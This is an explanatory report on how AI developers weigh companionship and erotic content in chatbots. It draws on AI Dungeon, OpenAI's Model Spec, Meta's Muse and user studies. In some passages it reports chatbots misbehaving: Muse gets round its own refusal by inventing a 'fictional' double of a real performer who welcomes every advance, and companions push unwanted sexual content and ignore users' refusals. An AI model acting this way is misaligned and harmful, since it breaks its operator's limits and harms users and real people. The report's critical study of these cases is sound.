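# How AI developers decide contested value questions such as companionship and erotic content

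## What developers have to decide

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play almost any role in conversation and write almost any kind of text, so the companies that train them have to decide what to allow. They disagree about whether a chatbot may act as an adult's friend or romantic partner, and whether it may write erotic text for adults. OpenAI shelved a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT in March 2026, while Meta's Muse agent allows explicit chat for adults, according to reports from October 2026. People became attached to chatbots long before either product. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) traces this attachment to ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' sentences back into questions, and Weizenbaum was alarmed that people confided in it.

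### One request, several choices

Suppose an adult asks a chatbot to be her boyfriend. They talk most evenings, and a few weeks later she asks it to write a sex scene between the two of them. How the chatbot should respond depends on at least seven questions, which a company can answer separately.

Developers have to decide whether a chatbot may play a user's lover and whether it may claim to have feelings for her. A company could allow the role on the understanding that a chatbot, like an actor, can play a lover without being one. Claiming feelings is harder to justify. If the user steps out of the story and asks whether the chatbot really loves her, a yes is a factual claim about the software, and she may rely on it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, includes a similar example in which a user confesses romantic feelings. In the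 approved reply, the chatbot responds warmly and says the feelings are fine as long as they don't damage real-life relationships. In the rejected reply, it returns the feelings and hints at an exclusive bond.

Developers also have to decide whether a chatbot may flirt first, as opposed to flirting back when a user does. OpenAI rules out "proactive flirtation", so a model may offer a lonely user conversation but may not tell him that it wishes it could hold him.

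Developers must decide separately whether a companion remembers past conversations. Without memory, an AI boyfriend starts each conversation with no knowledge of earlier ones. Memory is a feature of the product, so a rule about what the model may write does not settle this decision. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes the general point that the specification describes the model, while memory and monitoring belong to the wider system.

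Developers have to decide whether a companion chatbot may plead with a user to stay when she says goodnight, or ask her one more question. Rijo describes companion products as designed so that conversations never quite end, with commercial success measured by the depth and length of the relationship. A company that lets users leave easily may therefore lose revenue. OpenAI has committed to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That wording does not define how much time with an AI companion is beneficial, which is a large part of what people disagree about.

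The last two choices are how explicit a scene may be and who may read it. Explicitness comes in degrees. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a steamy story set on a train, and the approved answer builds tension without explicit detail. The company also has to decide what counts as enough evidence that a user is an adult, since it has only the user's account and what they type to go on.

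### The words for it

In this report, a developer is the company that trains a model and sets its basic rules. An operator is a business that builds a product on that model within those rules. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. OpenAI's documents use "developer" to mean what this report calls an operator. A default is what the model does when neither the operator nor the user has chosen otherwise.

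A companion chatbot is a system that people build or use for a continuing personal relationship, whereas an ordinary assistant helps with tasks. California and New York define the term more exactly, based on what a system does or can do, whatever its maker calls it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers systems that give human-like responses, are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, along with certain video-game characters and voice-controlled speakers. New York's test, as Rijo summarises it, has three parts: the system keeps information between sessions to personalise its responses, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and carries on a dialogue about the user's personal matters. A general assistant that listened to someone's troubles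 for a year without ever asking how they felt would seem to meet the Californian definition but not the New York one.

Neither test requires anything sexual. Erotic content is material intended to arouse, and in most of what follows it means text written for an adult. Companionship and erotic content can each occur without the other. A widower might talk to a chatbot every morning about his garden, and a novelist might ask for help with one love scene and then close the window. With companionship, people mostly worry about what the relationship does to the user over months, and they would still worry if nothing sexual were ever said. With erotic content, they worry about the material itself and who might get hold of it. The woman with the artificial boyfriend raises both concerns, which is probably why the public argument so often treats them as one issue.

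### What is settled and what is contested

Two prohibitions are settled: sexual content involving minors, and sexual imagery of real people made or shared without their consent. In one document, OpenAI puts sexual content involving minors, fictional or real, in a category of its own that no context can excuse. The same document draws a "hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn, while discussing how OpenAI might permit erotica for adults. Companies with far looser rules agree about children. The text game AI Dungeon, for example, bans anything that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children.

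Within those limits, developers face contested value questions, on which informed people disagree because they weigh or understand values differently, and not only because they disagree about facts. Whether a filter will mistake an innocent sentence for an obscene one is a factual question that a test can answer. But two people could accept the same figures on how many users a romantic chatbot comforts and how many it leaves more isolated, and still disagree about whether to offer it. One may hold that adults are entitled to take that risk, the other that no company should sell them such a chatbot, and more testing would not obviously change either view. OpenAI makes a similar point when it explains why it writes rules down instead of leaving an intelligent model to work them out: "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make".

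The line between settled and contested questions is clear in principle. For example, fiction about coercion between invented adults falls outside both settled prohibitions, though a company may still refuse it, as OpenAI does outside artistic and similar contexts. But a small game studio in Utah was the first company to find out how hard the line could be to enforce.

### AI Dungeon

In December 2019 Latitude launched AI Dungeon, a game in which the player types what a character does or says and a language model writes what happens next. The game first ran on a model that OpenAI had released openly, and it attracted 100,000 players in its first month, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). In July 2020 Latitude added GPT-3, a much stronger model that OpenAI sold as a commercial service. OpenAI required most customers to use its filters for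 profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but it did not require Latitude to use them.

Sexual content was a popular use of the game. One player exploited a security flaw to download several hundred thousand adventures from four days in April 2021, analysed 188,000 of them, and found words suggesting explicit content in 31 percent. This amateur keyword count cannot distinguish a long erotic story from a single crude joke, but nobody has published a better figure, and Latitude declined to give its own.

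Some of the stories involved children. Wired reported that a new OpenAI monitoring system found them and that OpenAI demanded immediate action, but Latitude recalls in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it noticed the problem and approached OpenAI itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Wired that some moderation decisions are difficult, "but not this one". Hardly anyone opposed prohibiting such stories. On 26 April, according to Utah Business, Latitude began testing a filter without telling its players. Some players found that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning. Others were furious to learn that staff would read flagged stories, including private erotica about adults that broke no rule. In trying to enforce the prohibition, Latitude had also imposed a policy on adult erotica that nobody had set out to adopt.

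### Five places where a policy takes effect

A company's rule has no effect until someone builds it into the system. Developers can do this in five main places, and AI Dungeon had trouble in several of them.

The earliest decision is what to include in the training data. A model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, which contains a lot of sexual content. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to shift it towards a style or a rule. Latitude admitted that its own fine-tuning set contained unsafe material, which players discovered before the company did. It removed the material and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's underlying model had also learned from unsafe data. Latitude's game kept producing forbidden scenes, and the company banned some players for content they had not written.

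A model specification is a published document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. Developers use it as a target for training and testing. OpenAI's specification ranks its rules by who may override them. In the October 2025 version, the ban on sexual content involving minors and the rule against relationships that undermine a user's human ties are both at the top level, "root", which nobody can override in a conversation. The rule against erotica is one level lower, at "system", where operators and users still cannot lift it but OpenAI can, for example for one product or for users of a certain age. So OpenAI had left itself room to allow erotica for some adults, while its limit on companionship applied to everyone. Anthropic relies less on ranked rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, the company says that it generally prefers to cultivate judgement in the model, and accepts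 some loss of predictability in return.

Operators shape a model's behavior mostly through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A few paragraphs can give the model a name, a personality and a shared past with the user, or restrict it to discussing train times. The same model can therefore be a companion in one app and a timetable assistant in another, within the limits the developer has set.

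Filters are separate programs that check what the user types or what the model writes, and block or divert it. They can be crude. Wired describes an optional "safe mode" in AI Dungeon that screened out certain words, and some players thought it improved the erotic writing because the model used analogy and euphemism instead. A filter also covers only the model it is attached to. Techdirt reports that in August 2021, Latitude and OpenAI agreed that input which tripped OpenAI's filter would no longer stop the game, and Latitude would send it to its own models instead.

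Finally, account checks determine which rules apply to which person. They include warnings, bans and age assurance, which means any method of finding out whether a user is an adult. OpenAI added principles for under-18 users to its specification in December 2025, and says it applies content protections to users who tell it they are minors. Such checks are only as reliable as the company's information about the account. Adults may also have to give up some privacy to prove their age.

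The woman in the example gets only what all five allow. A developer may permit romance in its specification but still have a filter that ends the conversation at the first kiss.

### Why a developer cannot stay out of it

A company can't avoid the dispute by doing nothing. A model trained on the web and then left alone is not neutral, so doing nothing amounts to a permissive and erratic policy. Soon after AI Dungeon's launch, Wired reports, some players complained that sexual themes appeared unprompted, for instance when a character tried to mount a dragon to travel.

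Refusing everything is also a policy, and it can hurt people who have done no harm. One player, Mimi, who claimed to have written more than a million words with the game, some of them erotic, told Wired that it had let her explore parts of her psyche she had not known existed. Some OpenAI staff have worried that a ban on erotic chat rests on the same logic that once kept gay and transgender subjects out of print, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report. How a model refuses also matters. Anthropic warns that a model trained to always recommend professional help when feelings come up, even when this doesn't help the person, could learn to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Refusal also doesn't eliminate demand. Rijo reports that 214 romantic and adult companion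 apps had revenue of $162.8 million in the first half of 2026.

A developer can still reasonably refuse, on the view that it is more responsible for what its model writes than for what the model declines to write, just as many people think doing harm is worse than failing to help. But that is a moral judgment the developer has to make, and its decision affects its operators as well. Latitude had wanted to keep consensual adult content. By its own account, it had to choose between building filters in a hurry and adopting OpenAI's, which were too strict for a game with sex and fantasy violence.

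In late 2021, OpenAI's safety staff wrote some of the company's first content policies and forbade erotic content for the first time. Hindustan Times reports three reasons. Staff had begun to see warning signs in the mental health of some people who spent long periods with AI. The company's moderation tools were too imprecise to separate the mainstream erotica it was willing to allow from depictions of minors or of non-consensual acts. There was also a fear that erotic traffic would crowd out everything else, and one former employee recalled, "We didn't want to be just an erotica company."

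Only part of that reasoning concerns whether erotica is bad for adults. Better filters would resolve the concern about blunt tools, but not the one about the company's character. By then or soon afterwards, AI Dungeon had left OpenAI's service. The newspaper's sources say that OpenAI removed it, while Latitude says only that it changed its main provider. In the autumn of 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT with a model trained to refuse requests for erotica, which extended a rule written for a small developer platform to the general public.

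## Who disagrees, and on what grounds

People who build chatbots also disagree about these questions. Amelia Miller, who studies relationships between people and AI, interviewed dozens of developers at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asked whether AI should simulate emotional intimacy. Landymore reports in *Top Machine Learning Developer Speechless at Simple Question* that many had no clear answer. One researcher found it hard to say whether the effect on people would be good or bad. The head of an AI safety lab said that AI met "zero percent" of their emotional needs, while an executive at a conversational AI startup thought it would be "very arrogant to say companions are bad".

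The arguments behind these answers are mostly older than chatbots, and most of them mix factual predictions with value judgments.

### Adults should decide for themselves

The case for permission usually starts from a principle in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. On this principle, nobody has the right to prevent an adult from having an erotic conversation with a chatbot if it harms no one else.

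Meta defends its Muse agent in similar terms. Daniel Roberts, a spokesman, told Wired that Muse lets people over 18 have adult conversations if they choose and does not block legal adult behavior, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. Legality is a weaker ground than Mill's, since a company may decline to sell things that the law allows. Some users object to paternalism more directly. Eom, Renner and Chinn interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026). One disliked being seen as someone who must "need to be somehow rescued", and another suspected that company leaders used "benevolent paternalism" as a cover for cutting costs.

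Mill was writing about coercion, though, and a company that declines to write a sex scene isn't coercing the user, who can go elsewhere. Those who favor allowing such content can answer that a handful of companies control the best models, so their refusals affect the public much as a law would, and that Mill feared social pressure as well as the state. This answer gets weaker as more companies allow what OpenAI refuses.

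The seller's interest is a harder problem. Mill thought the law must tolerate gambling, but he hesitated over the keeper of a gambling-house, who profits by encouraging it. He wrote that this case lay on "the exact boundary line between two principles". A company that sells companionship by the month is in much the same position. Mill's principle therefore protects the woman who wants an artificial boyfriend more clearly than it protects the company that supplies it, and it is compatible with strict limits on what the product may do to keep her talking.

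### Relief for people who are alone

Another argument for permission is that chatbots comfort some people who are lonely, ill or isolated, and that it is cruel to take this comfort away without offering anything in its place. Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026), in *Technically Love*, found Reddit users who described AI partners as a support through loneliness, depression and breakups. Whether such comfort lasts is a factual question that people's own accounts cannot settle.

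Disabled users may also object on grounds of equal treatment. One person whom Eom and colleagues interviewed had filed a complaint against OpenAI under the Americans with Disabilities Act. A safety system had taken over a conversation and changed the chatbot's tone, and the participant "felt stigmatized just for having a feeling". The participant called the wider pattern "digital redlining", meaning that users who raise sensitive subjects get a more restricted service. The complaint was about losing control of a paid service in the middle of a conversation, which a company could fix without deciding whether to allow romantic conversations. A duty to treat disabled customers equally would not obviously require a company to offer those to anyone.

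Opponents point out that the comfort lasts only as long as the company provides it. In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) recounts that users described grief and betrayal on Reddit, where moderators posted suicide prevention resources, and that the company began restoring the feature within weeks. Supporters of permission can cite this episode as evidence of how much a restriction can hurt, while opponents can cite it as evidence that the company should never have encouraged the attachment.

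### Sexual expression and older censorship

Supporters of permission also argue that sexual writing is legitimate expression, and that rules against it have fallen hardest on sexual minorities. In 1928 an English court banned Radclyffe Hall's novel *The Well of Loneliness* as obscene. The book contains no explicit sex, but it sympathetically portrays love between women. Some OpenAI staff had this kind of history in mind when they worried about the company's ban on erotica.

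Recent evidence comes mostly from social media. Polyester's *How the Online Safety Act is Destroying the Sex Work Community* quotes Dr Carolina Are as saying that Britain's age-check rules have strengthened platforms' tendency to restrict content about queerness and sex, even when it complies with their guidelines. Dazed reports that Instagram deleted an estimated 45 or more accounts of queer and sex-positive creators and sex workers in one crackdown, including an educational archive on the history of fetish. Similarly, one participant in the interviews by Eom and colleagues described chatbot filters activating during a harmless conversation about female sexual health.

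The comparison with censorship is imperfect, because Instagram deleted work that people had made and shared, while a chatbot that declines to write a scene deletes nothing. A developer could also apply the same limit on explicitness to gay and straight couples. People who fear censorship doubt this would happen, because filters are crude and cautious companies block more than their rules require. A developer could check by sending a model pairs of requests that differ only in whether the couple is gay or straight. Equal treatment in these tests would largely resolve the worry about discrimination, but not the objection that adults should be able to write about sex.

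### Dependence and the sale of attachment

Critics of the companion business argue that companies exploit users by designing a product to make people attached to it, then charging them for continued access. In their view, it is wrong to profit from a need that you have deliberately cultivated in someone. James Muldoon and Jul Jeonghyun Parke call the result "cruel companionship", because companies sell intimacy through manipulative design while the product cannot return the user's feelings. Eom and colleagues add that such platforms really sell continuity, since subscribers may have to keep paying for the memory and responsiveness that sustain the relationship.

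Some users recognise the danger of emotional dependence. One told interviewers that she knew she was dependent on ChatGPT: "I am not blind. I see that I am." Another said that a change of model felt like having a companion "ripped out of my arms". But people mean different things by emotional dependence. Eom and colleagues class it as a risk that may lead to injury, and they distinguish it from harm that has already happened, such as distress when a platform removes a companion. One of their participants meant something stronger, that people become distraught whenever they lose access.

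People also depend on spouses, friends and dogs, and few people think that this alone makes those relationships harmful. Eom and colleagues themselves treat reliance as part of what makes any relationship intimate. But a company can change an AI companion overnight or move its memory to a more expensive subscription, and no third party has that kind of control over a spouse or friend. Exploitation is therefore a strong argument against certain designs and billing practices, but a weaker one against artificial romance in general. A company could address much of this objection by giving notice of major changes, letting users take their data elsewhere and offering a way to appeal, all of which Eom and colleagues recommend.

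### Feigned affection as deception

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the classic argument about deception in 2002, writing about robot dogs for the elderly. He argued that owners must delude themselves about their relationship with a robot pet to benefit much from it. He concluded that it is wrong to design a product that depends on this delusion, because people have at least a weak duty to see the world accurately. The Vatican's note on artificial intelligence, *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), also holds that misrepresenting AI as a person should always be avoided.

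Many users say they have no delusions about their companions. One man whom Eom and colleagues interviewed regularly reminded himself that he was talking to a language model. Another, raised on the Grimm brothers' fairy tales, said that anything promising to help with everything in your life is "not a miracle. That's a demon", and so withheld real names and information. People cry over novels without believing the characters exist, and perhaps companion users respond in much the same way.

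But people sometimes respond to something as if it were real even when they know it is artificial. Chang and colleagues found posts by people who recognised that their bots were commercial products and remained devoted to them. Some posters asked whether their bots got lonely without them. Unlike a novel, a chatbot can also answer when a user asks whether it loves her. The philosopher John Danaher disagrees with Sparrow. He argues that we judge human friends by their consistent behaviour, because we cannot inspect their inner lives, and that we should judge robots the same way. Few people would go that far, but Sparrow's argument is strongest against sincere claims of love, which a developer can forbid without forbidding romantic roleplay.

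### Human relationships and the good life

Some critics fear that artificial partners will displace human ones. Michael Salas, a counsellor at the American practice Vantage Point Counseling, argues that dating teaches people to handle rejection, conflict and repair. An AI partner offers comfort and desire without another person's moods or boundaries, so people who get used to it may find human partners needlessly difficult. It "does not build the same relational muscles", he says in WFTV's *Therapist warns AI romance could damage real-life connections*. Sherry Turkle made a similar case in *Alone Together* (2011), which describes machines that offer the illusion of companionship without the demands of friendship.

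This is largely a prediction, and one of the practice's own survey results complicates it. Adults who described their human relationships as successful were more likely than others to pursue romance with AI. That does not fit the idea that people retreat to chatbots because they cannot manage a partner, though it does not show that AI romance is good for couples. The effect also depends on what the chatbot replaces, which might be time with friends or time watching television.

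Some critics would still object if the prediction turned out to be false and people with artificial partners were just as content as everyone else. Philosophical perfectionists hold that some ways of living are better than others, whatever the person living them prefers, and that institutions should favour the better ones. Aristotle thought that the best friendship requires two people who each wish the other well for the other's own sake. On that view, someone whose only friend is a chatbot lacks something important even if he never misses it. Catholic teaching on sex is stricter. The Catechism condemns pornography, including simulated acts, for removing sex from the intimacy of the partners. That objection applies even if adults choose the material freely and a study finds that it does no harm.

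A developer may reply that it serves people of every faith and none, and should not impose one religion's idea of a good life on them. But it cannot entirely avoid relying on some idea of a good life. OpenAI's top-level rule against relationships that undermine a user's human ties is based on the assumption that those ties are worth protecting. A Catholic could fairly ask why the company protects friendship and not chastity. The best answer is probably that nearly everyone values friendship, including most users of companion apps, while far fewer accept the Church's teaching on sex. But that argument depends on broad agreement, so it gives a developer little guidance on questions where people disagree.

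### Partners who cannot refuse

The anthropologist Kathleen Richardson launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots in 2015. She argued that sex robots copy the relationship between a prostitute and a buyer of sex, in which the buyer can disregard what the other person wants. Her argument extends to erotic chatbots. A good sexual relationship requires attention to a partner who may say no, but a chatbot built to please has no wishes to respect. On this view, using one trains people to treat partners, and women in particular, as objects.

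In autumn 2026, an adult performer who uses the name Vanniall tested Muse after some of her fans told her that they practised talking to her with chatbots. She posed as a fan and asked Muse to play her at a convention. Muse declined to play a version of her who would refuse nothing, but *No One Is Like This* (Cole, 2026) reports that it then created a "fictional" character who was indistinguishable from her and welcomed every advance. Vanniall had chosen the scenario because a drunk fan had once tried to pull her towards the bathrooms at a real convention. She wanted to know whether Muse would discourage such a man, but it encouraged him. *IA Muse de Meta aceptó un juego de roles inapropiado* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Muse also made suggestive images of her from public photographs, though no nudes.

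Using a real woman's likeness without her consent would be objectionable even if the scene had been tender and realistic, so we can learn less from this case about invented characters, who can't be wronged by what people write about them. Critics of Richardson's position also point out that many users are women. One participant told Eom and colleagues that hostility to visible users came from discomfort with "neurodivergent women" expressing their sexuality on their own terms. Richardson's supporters can reply that the harm lies in the habits a user forms, whoever the user is, but they would need evidence that these habits carry over from chatbots to people.

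A developer could make its companions refuse sometimes, but this might not help much. Chang and colleagues cite tests in which companion systems objected to an act and then went along with it. Users, for their part, often complain that the chatbot ignores *their* refusals. One participant in the interviews deleted a companion after trying for weeks to stop its unwanted sexual behavior, and another had lasting nightmares after companions introduced sexual violence without warning. Feminist critics and companion users could agree on a rule against unwanted sexual behavior by companions, whatever they think of erotic roleplay that the user requests.

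### The danger to minors

The dispute is about whether adults should have erotic chatbots, since almost nobody argues that minors should. Opponents argue that companies should not offer them to anyone, because companies cannot reliably keep minors out and the consequences of a mistake can be terrible. They can cite cases such as that of a Florida teenager who killed himself after months of intense conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother alleged in a lawsuit that the product's design had contributed to his crisis.

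The users whom Eom and colleagues interviewed were divided about age checks. One supported them because adults can recognise when a conversation drifts somewhere inappropriate and steer it away, while children cannot. Another, who had worked with teenagers, expected them to get past any check, saying "Teenagers always do." But shops sell alcohol to adults although some teenagers get hold of it, so the fact that some teenagers get past age checks does not by itself justify a ban. Even when the failure rate is known, how many failures to accept for the sake of adults' freedom is a value judgment, and a person who thinks erotic chat has little value will accept very few.

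### What users say

Three studies of companion users show what they talk about and want, though all three rely on Reddit.

Fabes collected posts in July 2026 using 21 search terms such as "soulmate" and "my Replika", and analysed 5,504 of them from eight communities. Three language models coded each post, usually by majority vote. Only 45 percent of the posts concerned the writer's own relationship with a bot, and that relationship was the main topic in 970 of these. Of those 970, companionship and romance each accounted for about 46 percent, and sexual roleplay for 7.5 percent (73 posts).

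Fabes fairly concludes that public discussion of AI companions is not mainly about sex, but this doesn't show that the relationships are rarely sexual. Each post received only one topic, so a post mainly about companionship was not counted as sexual even if it mentioned erotic roleplay. Some communities ban explicit material, and people may not want to describe their sex lives to strangers. None of the search terms was sexual, which probably further lowered the share of posts counted as sexual. The models also agreed only moderately.

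Chang and colleagues searched about 1.4 million posts, written between 2017 and August 2025, for people who disclosed a romantic relationship with an AI. Filtering left 3,383 posts, of which they analysed 3,292 from 24 communities. Software grouped the posts by topic, and the researchers named the groups after reading samples. Technical problems made up 31 percent of the posts, platform rules and moderation 26 percent, risky or unwanted bot behavior 20 percent, and users' own behavior and its consequences 17 percent. Only 6 percent were mainly happy accounts of the relationship. The odds that a post concerned platform rules rose by about 36 percent a year, while the odds that it was a happy account fell by about 30 percent a year.

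More than 6 percent of these users may have been happy, since people go to forums when something breaks, and a contented user's bug report would count as a technical problem. When Fabes coded emotion separately from topic, 33 percent of posts about the writer's own bot were positive, 18 percent negative and 16 percent mixed. Both studies found a good deal of ambivalence, and Chang and colleagues describe people who thought their AI relationship was harming them but still hesitated to end it.

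In November 2025, Eom and colleagues interviewed adults who had used AI companions for between four months and five years. Participants generally wanted neither a ban nor an unregulated market. One wanted the chatbot to intervene over suicide or paedophilia but not in ways that "neuter the personality of the AI". Another supported age limits but objected to attaching names and birth dates to accounts. Several described developers who ignored complaints or blamed the person complaining. The participants were all people who had kept using companions. Those who had quit after a bad experience were unlikely to see the recruitment posts and might well want stricter rules.

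### Adult performers and Muse

Adult performers object less to Meta's erotic chatbot than to the company's double standard. Meta's rules for Instagram and Facebook forbid the kind of explicit sexual language that Muse produces on request. The performer Vanniall says Instagram restricts her account even though she has broken no rule. She told Wired that "it's not fair that they get to pull money out of people" with a sexual AI agent while Meta prevents real adults from showing any sensuality. *Meta autorise son IA à envoyer des sextos* (Loupia, 2026) describes the same complaint from other creators whose Instagram accounts have been restricted repeatedly.

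Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokeswoman, replied that a private conversation between an adult and an AI agent, on a platform for over-18s, is very different from promoting services on a social network. She is right that they differ, since a teenager scrolling through Instagram might see a performer's post but not a stranger's conversation with Muse. But she did not explain why Meta provides an adults-only space for its software and none for human performers. Tony Genius, who makes adult films and sells content on the subscription site OnlyFans, suggested a separate version of Instagram for verified adults.

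The performers also have an economic interest. Genius fears that AI-generated material will displace human performers, and Jiz Lee, another creator, wants to know whether Meta trained Muse on performers' work and paid anyone for it. None of this shows that erotic chat is bad for its users. Meta could resolve the complaint about unfairness either by relaxing its rules for people or by tightening them for Muse.

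### What the public thinks

Recent opinion surveys are mostly about fidelity. In August 2026 AI Girlfriend Coach, a site that reviews companion apps, commissioned a survey of 2,150 US adults and kept 1,709 responses after removing suspicious ones. It asked whether they would consider a partner's "romantic or intimate relationship with an AI companion" to be cheating (wording as reported in Cyprus Mail's *When the other person isn’t real*, 2026). About 51 percent said yes, 21 percent said no but would be uncomfortable, and 28 percent saw no cheating because an AI is not a real person.

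Current users of such apps were stricter than everyone else. Of these users, 81 percent said that a partner's AI romance could count as cheating, compared with 44 percent of people who had never used one. Using the apps may make people take AI romance more seriously, or people who already take it seriously may be more likely to try the apps.

Other surveys suggest that young adults are stricter too. Vantage Point Counseling surveyed 1,012 US adults, and 57 percent of those aged 18 to 29 said that having an AI romance while in a human relationship was cheating and unacceptable, while half of those over 60 said it was not cheating. Talker Research asked 2,000 US adults in July 2026 about flirting with an AI. IBTimes UK's *AI 'Dirty Talk' Is the New Dating Trend* reports that 24 percent considered it cheating or a dealbreaker, compared with 36 percent of Generation Z. The lower overall figure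 may reflect the question, since flirting is much milder than a relationship.

Young adults are the most likely to have sexual conversations with AI. Talker Research found that 27 percent of Generation Z respondents had had "naughty" conversations with AI, compared with 2 percent of baby boomers. Fifteen percent of men reported flirty or romantic chats, compared with 8 percent of women. In Germany, a study of 2,658 adults found that 32 percent had used AI for some form of sexual activity in the past year. In France, the polling company Ifop found that 8 percent of about 2,600 adults had had erotic conversations with AI, and more than half of the companion users it surveyed reported feeling addicted.

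Differences between countries are hard to judge from these figures because the survey questions differ so much. Even within the United States, Talker Research found that 11 percent of adults reported a flirty or romantic conversation with AI, while Vantage Point found that 28 percent reported an intimate or romantic relationship, which should be rarer. Vantage Point's respondents included Alexa and Siri among their AI partners, so some may have understood "relationship" loosely. The published results give no breakdown by religion, although religious views are among the clearest sources of disagreement.

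These surveys are less useful to a developer than they seem, because people can disapprove of something without wanting companies to refuse it to others. Someone who would leave a partner over an AI girlfriend may still think that single adults should be free to have one.

### Where each group stands

Most of the groups below rely on both facts and values. The last column gives the ground that does more of the work.

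| Group | What they want | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| Committed companion users | Continued access, notice of changes, and safeguards that do not shame them | Evaluative: adults may judge their own risks |
| Meta, on Muse | Freedom to offer lawful sexual chat to adults | Evaluative: adults' choice within the law |
| Queer and sex-positive creators | Rules that do not suppress legitimate sexual expression | Factual: how companies apply bans in practice |
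| Adult performers | The freedom that Meta gives Muse, and answers about training data | Evaluative: fair treatment |
| Critics of the companion business | Limits on design and billing that exploit attachment | Evaluative: what counts as exploitation, given how the products work |
| Therapists such as Salas | Caution, and openness between human partners | Factual: the effect on relationship skills |
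| Critics of feigned affection, such as Sparrow | No products that depend on users deluding themselves | Evaluative: the importance of honesty |
| Feminist critics such as Richardson | No artificial sexual partners built to comply | Evaluative: what sex should involve, supported by a prediction about habits |
| The Catholic Church | No pornography, and no AI that passes for a person | Evaluative: the purpose of sex and the nature of persons |
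| Opponents who cite the danger to minors | No erotic or romantic chatbots while minors can get in | Factual: how often age checks fail and what harm follows |

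## What studies show about the effects

Defenders of companion chatbots expect them to relieve loneliness, while critics expect them to create dependence and crowd out friends. Researchers have tested some of these predictions in trials that randomly assign people to different chatbots. Most of the effects they found were small, and the trials have focused on conversation that is neither romantic nor sexual.

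### How common companionship is

Companionship makes up a small share of messages to general assistants. OpenAI and outside economists classified about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations and found that 1.9 percent of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection (cited in Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). In Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude, companionship and roleplay together accounted for less than 0.5 percent of conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay for less than 0.1 percent. But both companies had trained their models to discourage or refuse erotic roleplay, so these shares partly reflect the companies' rules.

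Surveys, which count people instead of messages, give much higher figures. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8 percent did so weekly and 4 percent daily. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a breakup once a year is part of that third but adds very few messages to OpenAI's count.

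Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship also depend on how companionship is defined. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27 percent of US adults who use the internet turn to AI for "social, emotional and personal purposes". This category covers more than companionship. Among these users, 67 percent had sought advice about health and lifestyle and 41 percent about money, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*. In Germany, the industry association Bitkom asked a narrower question, and 5 percent of men and 4 percent of women said they had a companion avatar in a dedicated app.

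*Emotional Attachment to AI Chatbots* (2026) compares four countries using 7,027 valid responses to an online survey from July and August 2025. According to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, 28.7 percent of chatbot users in China had used a social chatbot (one built for companionship, such as Replika), compared with 14.5 percent in South Africa, 9.2 percent in the United States and 5.9 percent in Germany.

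Many people who had never used a companion app also showed signs of attachment. osna.fm's *Chatbot Bonds* reports that across the four countries, 35 percent of respondents missed their chatbot after some time without it and 60 percent addressed it politely. Politeness is weak evidence of attachment, since plenty of people say please to a machine out of habit. Stronger evidence is that 21 percent named a chatbot as their first choice for sharing secrets. Silicon Canals adds that people with larger social networks were more attached, contrary to the researchers' expectations and to the stereotype of the companion user as someone with nobody else to talk to.

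Romance is more common on companion apps, although users' descriptions of themselves may hide it. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that only 3.6 percent of continuing users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, described their chatbot as a romantic or intimate partner. An earlier study of the same app, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), examined chat histories that some users donated. About 79 percent of the conversations donated by users who said they mainly wanted entertainment included romantic exploration. People can evidently write romantic stories with a chatbot without considering it a partner.

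The share of sexual roleplay is harder to establish. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that roleplay accounts for 43 percent of the conversations in which people treat ChatGPT as a companion, but that category includes fantasy adventures as well as sexual scenes. An older study of Microsoft's chatbot Zo, *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), separated users seeking non-sexual companionship from those seeking "adult" conversation. About 9 percent of users mainly wanted non-sexual companionship, and they came back most often. Users who wanted "adult" conversation exchanged more messages in each session.

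### Relief in the short term

The best evidence in favour of companion chatbots is that people feel less lonely soon after using one. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues tested this in five studies, including several experiments and a week of repeated use. Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger, according to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Loneliness fell more among people who felt heard by the chatbot.

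A stranger is a fairly low standard of comparison. The same review describes a study in which texting daily with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion. The study may have favoured the humans, because the pairs had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

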